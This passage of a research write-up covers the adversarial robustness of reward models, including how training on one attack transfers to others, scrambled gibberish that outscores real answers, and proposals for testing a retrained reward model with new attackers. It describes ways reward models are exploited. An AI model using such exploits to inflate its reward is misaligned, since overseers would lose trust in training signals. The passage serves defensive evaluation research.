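The medium-strength results in the table allow a rough version of this calculation, comparing training on one attack method with training on another. Training on gradient-guided swaps gave 75% as much protection against character and word edits as training on those edits did. Training on the edits gave 27% as much protection against the swaps as training on the swaps did. Against inserted sentences, training on the swaps gave only 13% as much protection as training on inserted sentences did.

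Researchers should search for new exploits in each final reward model instead of replaying old attacks. Ziegler and colleagues' last classifier resisted most of the rewrites aimed at earlier versions, but contractors could still find new failures in under half an hour. The new attacker should start from a different language model and have a larger budget than any attacker used in training. People or a reliable program should check its successes, since some edits that raise the score also improve the response.

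Gibberish would be a demanding held-out test of retraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training on their scrambled text as a defense but leave it to future work. Text from their two ways of scrambling the vocabulary also outscored GPT-5's answers on a second Skywork reward model, 98% and 93% of the time. Researchers could train a reward model on the output of one scrambling and let a new attacker use the other. If the second attack worked as well as it did before retraining, the reward model would have learned to reject particular strings rather than gibberish in general.

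A repaired reward model needs both these tests and a long policy-training run. Tamber and colleagues combined held-out attacks with policy training, but their reward models did not go through repeated rounds of retraining. Adv-RM's reward models did go through repeated rounds, but Bukharin and colleagues did not report how well they resisted a different method of attack.
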